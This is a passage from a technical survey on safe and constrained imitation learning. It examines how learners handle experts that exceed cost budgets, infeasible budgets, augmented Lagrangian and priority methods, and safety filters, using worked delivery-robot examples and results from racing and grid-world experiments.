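Discarding runs that exceed the budget can also make a risky route look safe, because only its lucky runs are kept. Suppose again that the short route has a 50% chance of costing 20 and otherwise costs nothing. Once the runs that cost 20 are removed, two thirds of the remaining runs take the short route and the rest take the long one. A robot that copies them will take the short route two thirds of the time, at an average cost of 6.7. This is more than twice the budget, even though every run it learned from cost nothing.

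### Adding a goal or a reward

A reward for reaching cell 10 gives the learner information that the corridor's demonstrations lack. Suppose the learner minimises total variation distance minus a bonus B times its probability of reaching the goal. The detour then scores better than stopping at cell 5 if B is above 0.4, but it beats the mixture, which reaches the goal half the time, only if B is above 0.9. With a bonus of 0.6, for example, the mixture scores 0.15 and the detour 0.3, so the learner prefers the mixture.

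This brings back the problem of choosing a weight. A designer can instead require the learner to reach the goal in at least 95% of runs, and add a second multiplier that rises whenever the success rate is below 95%. This threshold is easier to choose than B, but it may be incompatible with the cost budget.

Unlike discarding demonstrations, a goal signal can work even when all of them exceed the budget. But the learner has to find a route within budget without their help, since they all take a different route. If the detour takes ten moves, each with two choices and only one of them right, a learner choosing at random will complete it about once in 1,000 runs.

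A designer who cannot write down a full reward may still be able to define success. For example, it is simple to test whether a parcel arrived, even if nobody can specify how a robot should move along a pavement. The robot can then learn how to move from the demonstrations, wherever the budget permits that behavior.

### Demonstrations for a constrained learner

Another remedy is to give the learner different demonstrations. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher who knows the reward and a learner who has to infer it from the teacher's behavior. The learner tries to match the teacher's feature expectations, which are discounted counts of things such as objects collected. If its own constraints prevent an exact match, it chooses the permitted policy whose counts are closest.

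In one example of the problem, an agent moves around a grid collecting stars worth 1 and pluses worth 0.9. Objects reappear as soon as the agent collects them, so the best unconstrained policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. The learner, however, may spend only 10% of its time within one cell of a green "distractor". The permitted policy that most closely matches the star policy earns clearly less than another policy the learner could have learned from a different demonstration.

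With exact feature counts, the gain from allowing for the learner's constraints is

(highest reward of any permitted policy) − (reward of the closest permitted match to the unconstrained optimum)

The gain can't be negative, because the closest match is itself a permitted policy, but it may be zero. If the delivery robot earns more for the short route, the best permitted policy takes that route in 30% of runs, which is what the robot would do anyway. In the corridor, by contrast, a learner that would otherwise stop at cell 5 reaches the goal if the teacher demonstrates the detour.

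Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated 10 × 10 grids, with green distractors near the stars and yellow ones near the pluses. The learners could break their own constraints, but the penalty was twice that for failing to match the teacher. The table gives the average reward of five learners.

| What the learner avoids | Teacher who ignores the constraints | Teacher who allows for them |
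|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green distractors up to 1 cell away | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| As above, plus green 2 cells away and yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| As above, plus yellow 1 cell away | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| As above, plus yellow 2 cells away | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The scores are near zero because the first teacher mostly demonstrates stars that the learner will not approach, and gives the learner little evidence that anything else is valuable. With better demonstrations, the learner that avoids only nearby green distractors recovers 90% of the unconstrained reward. The gain shrinks as the constraints rule out more of the grid.

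Unlike that teacher, one who doesn't know the constraints can generally do no better than ignore them, unless the learner's behaviour provides some feedback. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore designed two teachers that work in rounds. One keeps an estimate of what the constraints allow and demonstrates the best policy within it. If the learner's counts then fall short of the demonstration, the teacher rules out part of the estimate and tries again. By the end, the learner's reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best permitted reward. With m linear constraints and k reward features, this takes on the order of m^k rounds, which grows quickly with the number of features.

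The other teacher starts from what the learner just did and demonstrates something slightly more rewarding. The learner's reward then rises in every round, provided the teacher can always find such a demonstration. In the experiments, both teachers performed nearly as well as one that knew the constraints. The first teacher got slightly worse in later rounds, which Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute to approximations in how the learner computed its closest match.

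This kind of teaching goes further than discarding over-budget demonstrations because it produces demonstrations within the budget where none existed. It needs a teacher who is still available and can perform the task within the learner's budget. An expert who exceeds the budget out of habit could do this, but not one who knows no lower-cost way to perform the task. The evidence so far comes from small grids with computed teachers, and a human teacher may be slower to work out what the learner needs to see.

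### The over-budget expert as a temporary guide

If a reward is available, the learner can use the expert for guidance early on and depart from it later. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, developed a method called SPACE for this purpose. Its baseline policy can come from demonstrations or another agent, and may break the constraint. Each iteration has three steps:

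1. Change the policy to increase the reward, with a limit on the size of the change.
2. Move the result to the nearest policy whose divergence from the baseline is at most h.
3. Move that result to the nearest policy whose expected cost is within the budget.

The cost step comes last, so it prevails if the baseline and the budget conflict. The distance h starts small and grows when the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before. The new value is

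h ← h + v (J_c(π) − d)²

where v is a positive constant. For the delivery robot, no policy within the budget has a KL divergence from the expert below 0.583, so the baseline and budget are incompatible until h reaches that value. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes them compatible. They do not guarantee that the enlarged region contains the best permitted policy.

The convergence proof assumes that the permitted set and the region around the baseline are both convex in the policy's parameters, which is rarely true for neural networks. Each iteration also uses linear and quadratic approximations of the exact steps, so a policy can still exceed the budget after the third step.

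Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic-control tasks and a car race in which the agent could brake at most five times. For the race, they trained the baseline on a human player's low-scoring driving. With five random seeds per task, SPACE averaged 40% more reward than leading safe reinforcement learning methods and a tenth as many cost violations. In the race, its divergence from the human baseline fell at first and then rose, which is consistent with it relying on the baseline early and needing it less later.

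The comparison also shows how imitation can conflict with the cost limit. Two of the rival methods added a fixed-weight term to the objective for imitating the baseline. They failed to improve the reward and broke the constraint more often, which Yang and colleagues attribute to constant supervision from a baseline that was neither safe nor good. Two others reduced the weight over time and improved only slowly. All four started with a weight of 1, so tuning it might have improved their results. Within SPACE itself, though, the adjustable distance did matter, as SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward when h could grow as when it was fixed, on a task in which a robot circles inside a safe zone.

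An over-budget baseline can even be preferable to a cautious one early in training. On the two robot tasks, Yang and colleagues compared a baseline that earned a high reward but broke the constraint with one that had almost no cost. The over-budget baseline led to faster learning early on, and the cautious one to faster learning later. SPACE kept within the budget with both. Discarding the over-budget demonstrations would have lost that early benefit. But SPACE uses the reward to determine its final policy, which may look nothing like the expert's, so it may not suit a designer who wants the expert's style.

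### Imitating only the good runs

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) makes discarding part of a training loop. Its method, SIM, starts with an existing policy and labels the runs that policy produces as good or bad. A good run stays within the budget and earns at least a set reward, and all other runs are bad. SIM trains the policy to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones, then labels the new runs the policy produces and repeats the process.

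If the starting policy is over budget, Hoang and colleagues label every run that costs more than the budget as bad in their theory. The ideal solution gives those runs zero probability and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest. It is feasible because every remaining run is within the budget, so their average cost is too.

This is stricter than a limit on average cost. Every short run by the delivery robot costs 10, which exceeds the budget of 3, so the ideal solution always takes the long route. That solution's KL divergence from the expert is 1.609, compared with 0.583 for the best policy under the average-cost limit. The theory also assumes that some policy can produce the ideal distribution of runs, which is false when the short route's cost is random.

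SIM itself trains a classifier to separate bad runs from a mixture of good runs and the learner's latest ones, and changes the policy to move away from the bad runs. The classifier and the policy work towards the same end, unlike the opponents in GAIL. (The published formula for the policy update has the wrong sign: maximising it as printed would draw the learner towards the bad runs.)

The experiments come close to the over-budget case, because Hoang and colleagues trained the starting policies with a cost limit of 28 and then gave SIM a limit of 18. They report that SIM stayed safe and earned more reward than the other constrained methods in six Safety Gym environments, with six random seeds each. SIM did better when the starting policies had received more training, but it outperformed an ordinary Lagrangian method even with the less trained ones.

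When Hoang and colleagues discarded the bad runs and cloned only the good ones in two environments, the resulting policy earned a high reward but exceeded the limit. Cloning errors may have led it into states that the good runs never covered, or some of those runs may have been good only by luck. Versions of SIM that learned from only the good runs or only the bad ones also did worse than the full method. Costly runs therefore seem worth keeping as examples of what to avoid.

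SIM's main advantage over discarding is that it can generate new runs, so it may still work when no demonstration is within the budget. But it needs a reward to separate useful runs from idle ones, and it must first generate some good runs. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method will not work if strict constraints make feasible runs hard to generate. A learner that starts as an exact copy of the corridor's expert has this problem, because all of its runs cross the hazard. Avoiding those runs may teach it to stop at cell 5, but it will have no good run to imitate until it happens to find the detour.

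## Budgets that no policy can meet

An expert can exceed a budget that some other policy meets. If every policy exceeds the budget, the budget is infeasible. Suppose roadworks raise the cost of the delivery robot's long route from 0 to 4, while the short route's cost stays at 10 and the budget stays at 3. The lowest-cost policy now has an average cost of 4, and the expert, who takes the short route in 80% of runs, has an average cost of 8.8.

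### A multiplier with no ceiling

Each update adds α(J − d) to the multiplier λ, where α is the step size. The excess J − d is now at least 1 for every policy, so λ rises by at least α at every update. The table uses α = 0.05 and assumes the robot finds its exact best policy under KL(learner‖expert) at every λ. The last column is imitation's share of the total weight, 1/(1+λ).

| Updates | λ | Share of short route | Cost | Weight on imitation |
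|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 8.80 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 41% | 6.47 | 78% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.9% | 4.05 | 50% |
| 100 | 5.53 | 0% | 4.00 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 50.5 | 0% | 4.00 | 2% |

Here the dual function approaches λ + 1.609 as λ grows, so it increases without limit. Because each of its values is a lower bound on the divergence of any feasible learner, no feasible learner exists.

With exact calculations this would do little harm, because the robot would end up on its lowest-cost route. But λ also multiplies any error in the estimated cost. Suppose there are two long routes that both cost 4, and the expert takes one through a park in 15% of runs and one along a canal in 5%. The best policy then favours the park by 3 to 1 at every λ. But if the robot overestimates the park's cost by 0.05, or about 1%, when λ is 50.5, it will favour the canal by about 4 to 1, despite the demonstrations.

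When a budget is feasible with some slack, by contrast, the optimal multiplier λ* has an upper bound. If some policy costs ξ less than the budget and has divergence D₀ from the expert, then λ* ≤ D₀/ξ. If λ* were larger, that policy's Lagrangian, D₀ − λ*ξ, would be negative, and so would the dual's maximum, which can't be negative. Before the roadworks, the robot's long route gave an upper bound of 1.609/3 ≈ 0.54, and λ* was 0.223. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves a bound of this kind when the objective is a reward.

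*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) studies problems that change over time, where some episodes may leave no slack and the multiplier may have no finite bound. It addresses this with the quadratic term in λ described earlier. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, the robot's λ would stop at 10.

*Reward-Constrained Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave an early report of this instability in imitation learning. The learner clones human behaviour while keeping its expected reward above a threshold, so its multiplier λ penalises reward below that threshold. They noted that λ grows large and training becomes unstable when the threshold goes unmet for a long time. They therefore multiplied the constraint term by λ/(λ+1) and the imitation term by 1/(λ+1). This keeps the updates from growing with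 λ, but the imitation term's weight still shrinks. At λ = 50.5, imitation would have the same 2% of the weight as in the table.

Some designers may prefer to tolerate the excess. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, argued that people often set thresholds wrongly because they have no simulator to test them in, and that many violations are undesirable but not catastrophic. Their method tunes the multiplier's learning rate during training. They tested it on ordinary tasks and on tasks whose constraints could not be met, and they report a better trade-off between reward and violations than their baselines achieved. But if the budget is infeasible, the multiplier still keeps rising, though more slowly, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

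### Checking the budget first

The simplest precaution is to train a policy to minimize cost alone, without the demonstrations, and compare its cost with the budget. The robot's minimum cost is 4, so no policy can meet its budget of 3. If the minimum is below the budget, the difference is the margin ξ in the upper bound on λ*. If the minimum equals the budget, the budget is feasible, but there may be no finite multiplier that enforces it.

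The check is more reliable for showing that a budget is feasible than for showing that it is infeasible, because training may miss a policy that stays within budget. Finding such a policy proves that the budget is feasible, apart from measurement error. If 100 fresh runs average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 3, for instance, the 95% interval is about 2.2 to 3.4, which doesn't settle whether the policy meets a budget inside that range.

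A rising multiplier is ambiguous for the same reason. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the average excess over K updates is at most

(λ_K − λ_0) / (αK)

A lasting excess therefore forces λ to grow at least in proportion to the number of updates, but λ can also grow steadily when the budget is feasible. In the paper's counterexample, the budget is 0 and an agent chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent learns from a model that has no record of the danger and so predicts zero cost for both actions. Because λ multiplies the difference in predicted cost, which is zero, the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action, and the real costs raise λ indefinitely.

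Slow learning can look like an impossible budget. The same paper trained teams of agents to fight battles in *StarCraft II*, with a cost of 1 for each unit lost and a budget of 0. In two scenarios, λ rose linearly throughout the 100,000 training steps, and the teams still lost 4.2 and 6.8 units on average. Teams trained by an ordinary Lagrangian method with 50 times as much experience lost only 0.44 and 0.97. A budget of exactly 0 may still be impossible to meet, but most of the excess cost came from unfinished training.

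A budget can also be impossible to meet because the policy class is too small. Suppose a robot must drive through a narrow gap, and its network always adds a fixed amount of random noise to the steering. If the noise sends even the best policy in the class into a hazard costing 10 in 40% of runs, the minimum expected cost is 4, although a steadier policy would cost nothing. Repeating the cost-only training with less noise or a larger network can reveal this.

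Limits that are feasible separately may also conflict. In the robot example before the roadworks, suppose that the short route takes 5 minutes and the long one takes 20. The hazard budget of 3 allows the short route in at most 30% of runs, but a limit of 12 minutes on the average journey requires it in at least 53%. Testing each limit alone would miss this conflict, so the check has to include them all at once, for example by minimising hazard cost among policies that meet the time limit.

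### The augmented Lagrangian

If the limits can't be relaxed beforehand, the designer needs a rule for what the learner should do instead. The augmented Lagrangian method provides one. Its quadratic penalty appeared earlier as a way to damp oscillation. For a single budget, each round has two steps:

1. Find the policy that minimises D(ρ, ρ_E) + (1/2γ) max(0, λ + γ(J_c(π) − d))².
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + γ(J_c(π) − d)).

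The penalty parameter γ is positive and also serves as the step size. The policy from step 1 is the best response to the λ that step 2 then sets, which prevents the overshoot that occurs under the ordinary rule.

On an infeasible convex problem, the method approaches the solution of the "closest feasible problem", which has the same objective but shifts the constraints by the smallest amount that makes them feasible. After the roadworks, the robot's budget moves from 3 to 4. The robot then takes only long routes, and if there are two long routes, it divides its runs between the park and the canal in the expert's ratio of 3 to 1.

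Chiche and Gilbert first proved this kind of result for quadratic problems. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (Dai and Zhang, 2021) extended it to general convex problems. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) used weaker assumptions and also showed that the difference between the actual violation and the smallest possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√S, where S is the sum of the penalties γ used so far.

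λ still grows without bound under this method, because each round adds γ times an excess of at least 1. Errors in the estimated cost therefore eventually outweigh imitation here too. With a single budget and exact calculations, the ordinary rule leads the robot to the same policy as this method.

The method's limit is more useful when several constraints conflict, because it specifies the compromise that minimises the sum of the squared violations. In the example with a time limit, the robot takes the short route in 46% of runs, which puts it 1.6 over the hazard budget and 1.1 minutes over the time limit. But this compromise depends on the units. If the designer measures time in seconds, the time violation counts 3,600 times as much, and the robot takes the short route in 53% of runs, meets the time limit almost exactly, and has a hazard cost of 5.3.

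The choice of which constraints to relax also matters, as Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor show with linear examples. A designer who works with occupancy measures should relax only the budget and enforce the flow conditions exactly. After the roadworks, relaxing both would give the robot route probabilities that add up to only 0.76. Their total cost of 3.06 is close to the budget, but they do not describe a policy.

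### Ranking the constraints

An equal compromise is a poor choice if one limit protects people and the other protects comfort. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, by Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, therefore gives each group of constraints its own penalty. The ratio of the lower-priority penalty to the higher-priority one goes to zero over the rounds, though the lower-priority penalties must still add up to infinity. The learner then approaches the solution of a three-level problem:

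1. Meet the high-priority constraints exactly.
2. Among the policies that do so, minimise the violation of the low-priority constraints.
3. Among those that remain, minimise the imitation loss.

If the hazard budget has priority, the robot takes the short route in 30% of runs and exceeds the time limit by 3.5 minutes. If all the constraints are compatible, the method solves the original problem.

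The theorem assumes that the high-priority constraints are feasible. The set of available policies, the constraints and the imitation loss (with its regulariser) must all be convex, and the error in solving each round must shrink quickly. The proof also assumes, without working through the details, that the earlier single-penalty argument still works with two penalties whose ratio keeps changing.

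In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints*, Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita (2026) independently developed a similar hierarchy for linear constraints. Their method explicitly calculates how far to shift the constraints in each round. If the high-priority constraints are themselves infeasible, it minimises their violation first.

The limit of the two-penalty method does not depend on units, but its result after a finite number of rounds does. By the end of the experiment below, the penalty ratio had fallen to 1/45. At that ratio, the robot's compromise is to take the short route in 31% of runs if time is measured in minutes, close to the ideal 30%, but still in 53% if time is measured in seconds.

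### The toy car

Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya tested the method on a simulated car driving around a closed track, where a pedestrian may suddenly appear on a crosswalk. The expert follows the track with some random noise and brakes when it sees a pedestrian, with a deceleration chosen at random between 2 and 3. The low-priority constraint caps total acceleration, including braking and cornering, at 2.5. The high-priority constraint requires the car to brake hard enough to stop in time, with a deceleration of at least v²/(2x) at speed v and free distance x.

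These limits conflict when the pedestrian is too close. At a speed of 1.9, the fastest starting speed in the data, a car braking at 2.5 needs a distance of 0.72 to stop. If the pedestrian is closer than that, the car must break the acceleration limit or fail to stop in time. Discarding such demonstrations would remove the emergencies, where examples matter most for learning.

The researchers trained a network with four hidden layers on 1,000 expert runs, using 15 rounds of 5,000 gradient steps. They kept the pedestrian penalty at 15 and lowered the acceleration penalty from 5 to 1/3. They then tested each learned policy in 2,000 driving runs.

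| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints at the same level | 14% |
| Pedestrian constraint given priority | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the learner hits pedestrians more often than its expert does because it can't brake as hard. With both constraints at the same level, it violates each less than the expert does but still violates both. The hierarchy removes the collisions but requires some hard braking. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the true collision rate under these conditions is probably below 0.15%.

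The experiment does not isolate the benefit of the shrinking ratio. It does not include a learner with only the pedestrian constraint. Such a learner might also have avoided every collision, although it would have had no reason to limit its acceleration elsewhere. The experiment also lacks a learner with unequal but fixed penalties. The acceleration penalty was 15 in the equal-level version and never more than 5 in the hierarchy, so a lower fixed penalty might have achieved much of the improvement. The paper gives one collision rate per method, without the variation between training runs.

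### From the toy car to cost budgets

The results agree with the convex theory even though a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. However, the test was favourable because both constraints apply to the network's outputs at recorded states, where the braking rule is linear and the acceleration cap is convex, so only the network departs from the theory's assumptions. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya name richer policy classes and realistic large-scale benchmarks as the next step.

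An expected-cost budget also departs from the theory because it is convex only in the occupancy measure. The convex results still apply to small problems where the designer knows the dynamics and can solve for the occupancy measure as a full table. There, the designer could rank a collision budget above a fuel budget in the hierarchy.

An adversarial imitator with a neural policy has no such guarantee. The theory requires a nearly exact solution in every round, so this learner would have to complete a full adversarial training run each time, with ever smaller errors. The toy car's learner could calculate its constraints from recorded data, but a learner with an expected-cost budget has to estimate its cost from new runs whenever the policy changes.

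## Enforcing limits on each action instead of on average cost

An expected-cost budget d allows some runs to cost more than d as long as the average does not. A designer who wants a car to stay on the road in every run needs a limit on each action, like the toy car's braking rule. A set of safe actions in each state then replaces the budget, and the learner may choose only from that set.

If the delivery robot's short route counts as unsafe, the robot must always take the long one, because a set of safe actions can't allow a route on at most 30% of runs. Action limits therefore suit harms that should never happen, while budgets suit costs such as fuel that an operator is willing to average, and one robot can have both.

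### Safe actions and projection

An action can be harmless now and still make a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a robot is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. It can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared and chooses a new acceleration once a second. If it keeps its speed, it will be 6 metres from the wall a second later, but it will need 8 metres to stop. To avoid the crash, it must choose an acceleration between −1 and about −0.47 metres per second squared now.

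*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) defines an action as safe if it leads to a state from which some sequence of allowed actions can respect the limits forever. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) uses a similar definition over a fixed horizon, but also requires the action to stay safe whatever the other road users do.

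Projection replaces an unsafe action u with the closest safe one:

Π(u) = the safe action u' that minimises ‖u' − u‖²

For the robot near the wall, projection changes an acceleration of 0 to −0.47 but leaves −0.8 unchanged because it is already safe. A safety filter is a module that makes this correction while the machine is running.

Every safe action leads to a state that has another safe action, so a robot that starts safe and keeps using its filter stays safe in every run, including during training. This approach doesn't require tuning a multiplier or estimating an average cost.

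### What a safe set requires

Projecting an action requires knowing beforehand where it could lead, whereas enforcing a budget only requires measuring what the learner's runs cost. That knowledge comes from a model of the dynamics or a safe set that someone has already certified. The set of safe actions must also contain at least one action, and it should be convex so that only one point in it is closest to the proposed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, consider convexity a mild assumption because engineers usually work with a convex set that fits inside the true one. With this smaller set, the filter rejects some safe actions.

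Even with a model, nobody can check infinitely many actions. Geiger and Straehle check a sample and extend the result to nearby actions. Let w(a) be the worst safety cost that can follow action a if the car then uses its best fallback manoeuvre, so that a is safe when w(a) ≤ 0. If w changes by at most γ per unit of a, and one action scores −0.5, then every action within 0.5/γ of it is safe too. Their general value for γ is

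α max(1, β^T)

where α limits how fast the safety cost changes with the state, β limits how fast the next state changes with the current state or action, and T is the horizon. With β = 1.1 and T = 50, β^T is about 117, so each check covers very little ground. If the dynamics are linear, the safety cost is convex and all agents follow action sequences fixed in advance, checking the corners of a region is enough.

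A designer without a model can try to learn the safe set. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* trains one network to predict the next state and another to classify states as safe or unsafe. It labels states from successful runs as safe and states from failed runs as unsafe, except those close to safe states, since a run may go wrong only near its end. The method then penalizes the learner for heading towards states that the classifier considers unsafe. In a racing test with camera images, this learner completed 50 laps in a row within about 80 epochs of training, while ordinary cloning never got past ten. But the learned boundary isn't guaranteed to be correct, which matters in racing because the car spends much of its time near it.

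*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier function inside an adversarial imitation loop, using observations not labelled as safe or unsafe. The barrier function discourages actions that push the system towards unsafe states.

### Alternating imitation and correction

Cao and Borrelli use projection to train a policy that should not need a filter afterwards. Each iteration of their method, interleaved projected gradient descent, works as follows:

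1. Take one gradient step on the behaviour cloning loss.
2. Project the network's action in each training state onto that state's safe set.
3. Take several gradient steps that pull the network's actions towards these projected actions.

The number of safety steps grows in proportion to the logarithm of the iteration number. The demonstrations may contain unsafe actions, but safety must still be possible from every training state.

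The method can keep the projected actions fixed as targets during step 3 or recompute them before every safety step. With fixed targets, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but only if the network can reproduce all the targets exactly. A network that has to fit thousands of states usually can't, and its actions may then stay outside the safe set however many steps follow. Recomputing the targets only requires each step to move the actions mostly towards the safe set. The network then doesn't have to reach one particular safe action, but the one it reaches may be further from the demonstration than necessary.

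The convergence theorem for refreshed targets uses two error rates. κ measures how far an imitation step strays from the direct path towards the demonstrated actions, and κ_S measures how far a safety step strays from the direct path towards the safe set. If κ_S stays below 1 and the number of safety steps keeps growing, the actions approach the safe set in all training states. If κ + κ_S is also below 1, their eventual distance from the best safe imitation is at most

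d* (κ + κ_S) / (1 − κ − κ_S)

where d* is the root-mean-square distance of the demonstrated actions from the safe set. If both rates are 0.1, the bound is a quarter of d*. If both are 0.3, it is one and a half times d*. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the experts that most need correcting, and it disappears as the two rates approach a total of 1. With entirely safe demonstrations, d* is zero and the network converges to the demonstrated actions. None of this covers states outside the training data.

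The best safe imitation in this theorem is the demonstrations after projection, so a designer could project them once and clone the result. But projected actions lie on the boundary of the safe set, and the cloning loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they cross it. The safety steps correct only the errors that cross the boundary.

### Why a finite penalty is biased

A simpler method adds a penalty to the imitation loss, equal to λ/2 times the squared distance from the safe set. Suppose the expert near the wall keeps its speed, so the demonstrated acceleration is 0 and the safe limit is −0.47. If the imitation loss is half the squared error, the best compromise exceeds the limit by

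0.47 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10 the excess is 0.043, and with λ = 100 it is 0.005. It never reaches zero, because the slope of a squared distance is zero at the limit, where the imitation loss is still decreasing outwards. A Lagrange multiplier avoids this because its penalty is linear in the excess, so the penalty's slope at the limit is λ, and a finite λ can exactly offset the slope of the imitation loss.

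Raising λ also makes training harder. Under Cao and Borrelli's stability condition, the step size must be below 2/(1 + λ), which is about 0.02 when λ is 100. In interleaved training, the imitation step can stay the same size however many safety steps follow it.

They tested this on a small problem with a known answer. A network plans 20 accelerations to move an object to a target position without passing a limit just beyond it. The table shows, over three random seeds, the average distance between the learned plans and the best safe plans, and the share of test episodes that broke the limits.

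| Training | Distance from best safe plan | Episodes breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 4.24 | 58% |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Penalty, λ = 1,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Interleaved, fewest safety steps | 0.18 | 0% |
| Interleaved, most safety steps | 0.14 | 0% |

The penalty with λ = 100 comes closest to the best plan but breaks a limit in one episode in ten. Interleaving comes slightly less close but is almost always safe, and it takes fewer gradient steps in total. It suits this problem because the unconstrained plan was unsafe in about 70% of the training states and most corrections were useful. In a variant where the network chose one action at a time, only 1.5% of states needed correcting, and extra safety steps stopped helping.

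### The racing experiment

The main test was a simulated car race on an L-shaped track. The expert was a controller that plans ahead, and the learner collected data with DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. The safety filter checked 57 candidate actions and, of those that passed, chose the one closest to the proposed action. An action passed if a car that took it and then braked towards the centreline was predicted to stay on the track for 15 steps.

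Cao and Borrelli evaluated the final policies without a filter, from 120 starting positions per training seed. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 metres from the centreline or turned more than 90° away from the track's direction. The penalty and interleaving rows below use a safety weight of 10. In interleaving, this weight scales the size of the safety steps.

| Policy | Violating episodes | Share | Lap time (s) |
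|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 26% | 5.171 |
| Expert with filter | 0 of 120 | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 | 15% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 7% | 5.189 |
| Weighted penalty | 149 of 720 | 21% | 5.209 |
| Weighted penalty, as many safety updates as interleaving | 41 of 720 | 6% | 5.192 |
| Primal-dual, final λ about 4.4 | 56 of 360 | 16% | 5.201 |
| Primal-dual, final λ about 19 | 46 of 360 | 13% | 5.178 |
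| Interleaved, one safety step | 84 of 720 | 12% | 5.142 |
| Interleaved, fixed targets | 44 of 720 | 6% | 5.142 |
| Interleaved, refreshed targets | 7 of 720 | 1% | 5.139 |

Interleaving with refreshed targets is as fast as plain cloning and has about a fifteenth of its violation rate. Cloning the filtered expert removes more than half of plain cloning's violations but makes the car slower. It still fails in one episode in fifteen, even though its labels came from an expert with no violations. Refreshing the targets and taking several safety steps both seem to matter. The growing schedule matters less, since a constant seven steps led to violations in 9 of 360 episodes.

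A weight of 10 is unfavorable to the penalty method. At its best weight, 0.1, the penalty method matches the lap time of plain cloning and has violations in 21 of 360 episodes (6%). Interleaving does worse at that weight, with violations in 50 of 360 (14%). Interleaving's advantage appears only at weights of 10 and 100, where its violation rate is between 1% and 2%. Cao and Borrelli conclude that the weight only has to be large enough for interleaving but has to be tuned for the penalty method, and the results at the weights they tried support this.

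The 1% figure comes from six trained policies. Four had no violations, including the first three seeds, and the other two, which Cao and Borrelli added later, had five and two. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of interleaving, because interleaving used plain gradient descent for its safety steps while the penalty method used Adam throughout. Interleaving also took up to eight safety steps per batch and had to run the filter for each one. A designer who needs zero violations would still have to keep the filter on the finished car, as Cao and Borrelli recommend.

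### Where the improvement comes from

The convergence theorem can't explain the racing result, because racing breaks its conditions. The filter changed the network's action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps. All the actions depend on the same network weights, so correcting a few of them changes the others. Between 88% and 95% of the squared change in each block of safety steps fell on states that needed no correction. This puts κ_S at about 0.94 or higher, and the condition κ + κ_S < 1 fails. The filter's safe set also isn't convex, and the filter only approximates the closest safe action.

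Cao and Borrelli found a better explanation by retraining. They discarded the policy from a finished run and trained a new one on the run's final dataset by plain cloning, with three seeds. Policies trained on data from an interleaved run with seven safety steps had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for the interleaved policies. Policies trained on data from a plain-cloning run had violations in 110 of 360.

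So most of the safety seems to come from the data. The safety steps are largest early in training, when they change where the car drives, and the expert then labels the states it reaches. A policy that learns from those labels is safer even if it never takes a safety step. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 110 violations are twice as many as the original plain-cloning policies had, so retraining itself adds a lot of variation. Cao and Borrelli also didn't retrain on data from the penalty or primal-dual runs, so it isn't clear whether those methods did worse because their data was worse.

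Anyone who has only recordings trains on a fixed dataset, so they may not get the benefit seen in racing. The theory assumes a fixed dataset, but it guarantees a good result only when the safety steps stay accurate, which is more likely when many states need correcting.

### A safety layer inside the policy

Geiger and Straehle's method, FAGIL, adds a safety layer to a GAIL learner as the last stage of its policy and keeps it there after training. The discriminator therefore receives only corrected actions. The method divides the possible actions into a grid of boxes and checks each box for safety. An action in a safe box passes through unchanged. If the box is unsafe, the layer shifts and rescales it to fit onto the nearest safe box, and the action moves with it.

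Policy-gradient methods need the probability density of each action the policy takes, and moving whole boxes keeps this density simple to compute. Ordinary projection moves every unsafe action to the boundary, where probability concentrates and the density generally has no simple formula. With boxes, the density of a safe action is the sum of the densities of all the proposals that map to it, adjusted for any stretching.

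The policy also stores a fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, that it has already checked. If it finds no safe box at the next step, it carries out the fallback. A car that starts with at least one safe action therefore stays safe for the whole horizon, as long as the model covers everything the other vehicles can do.

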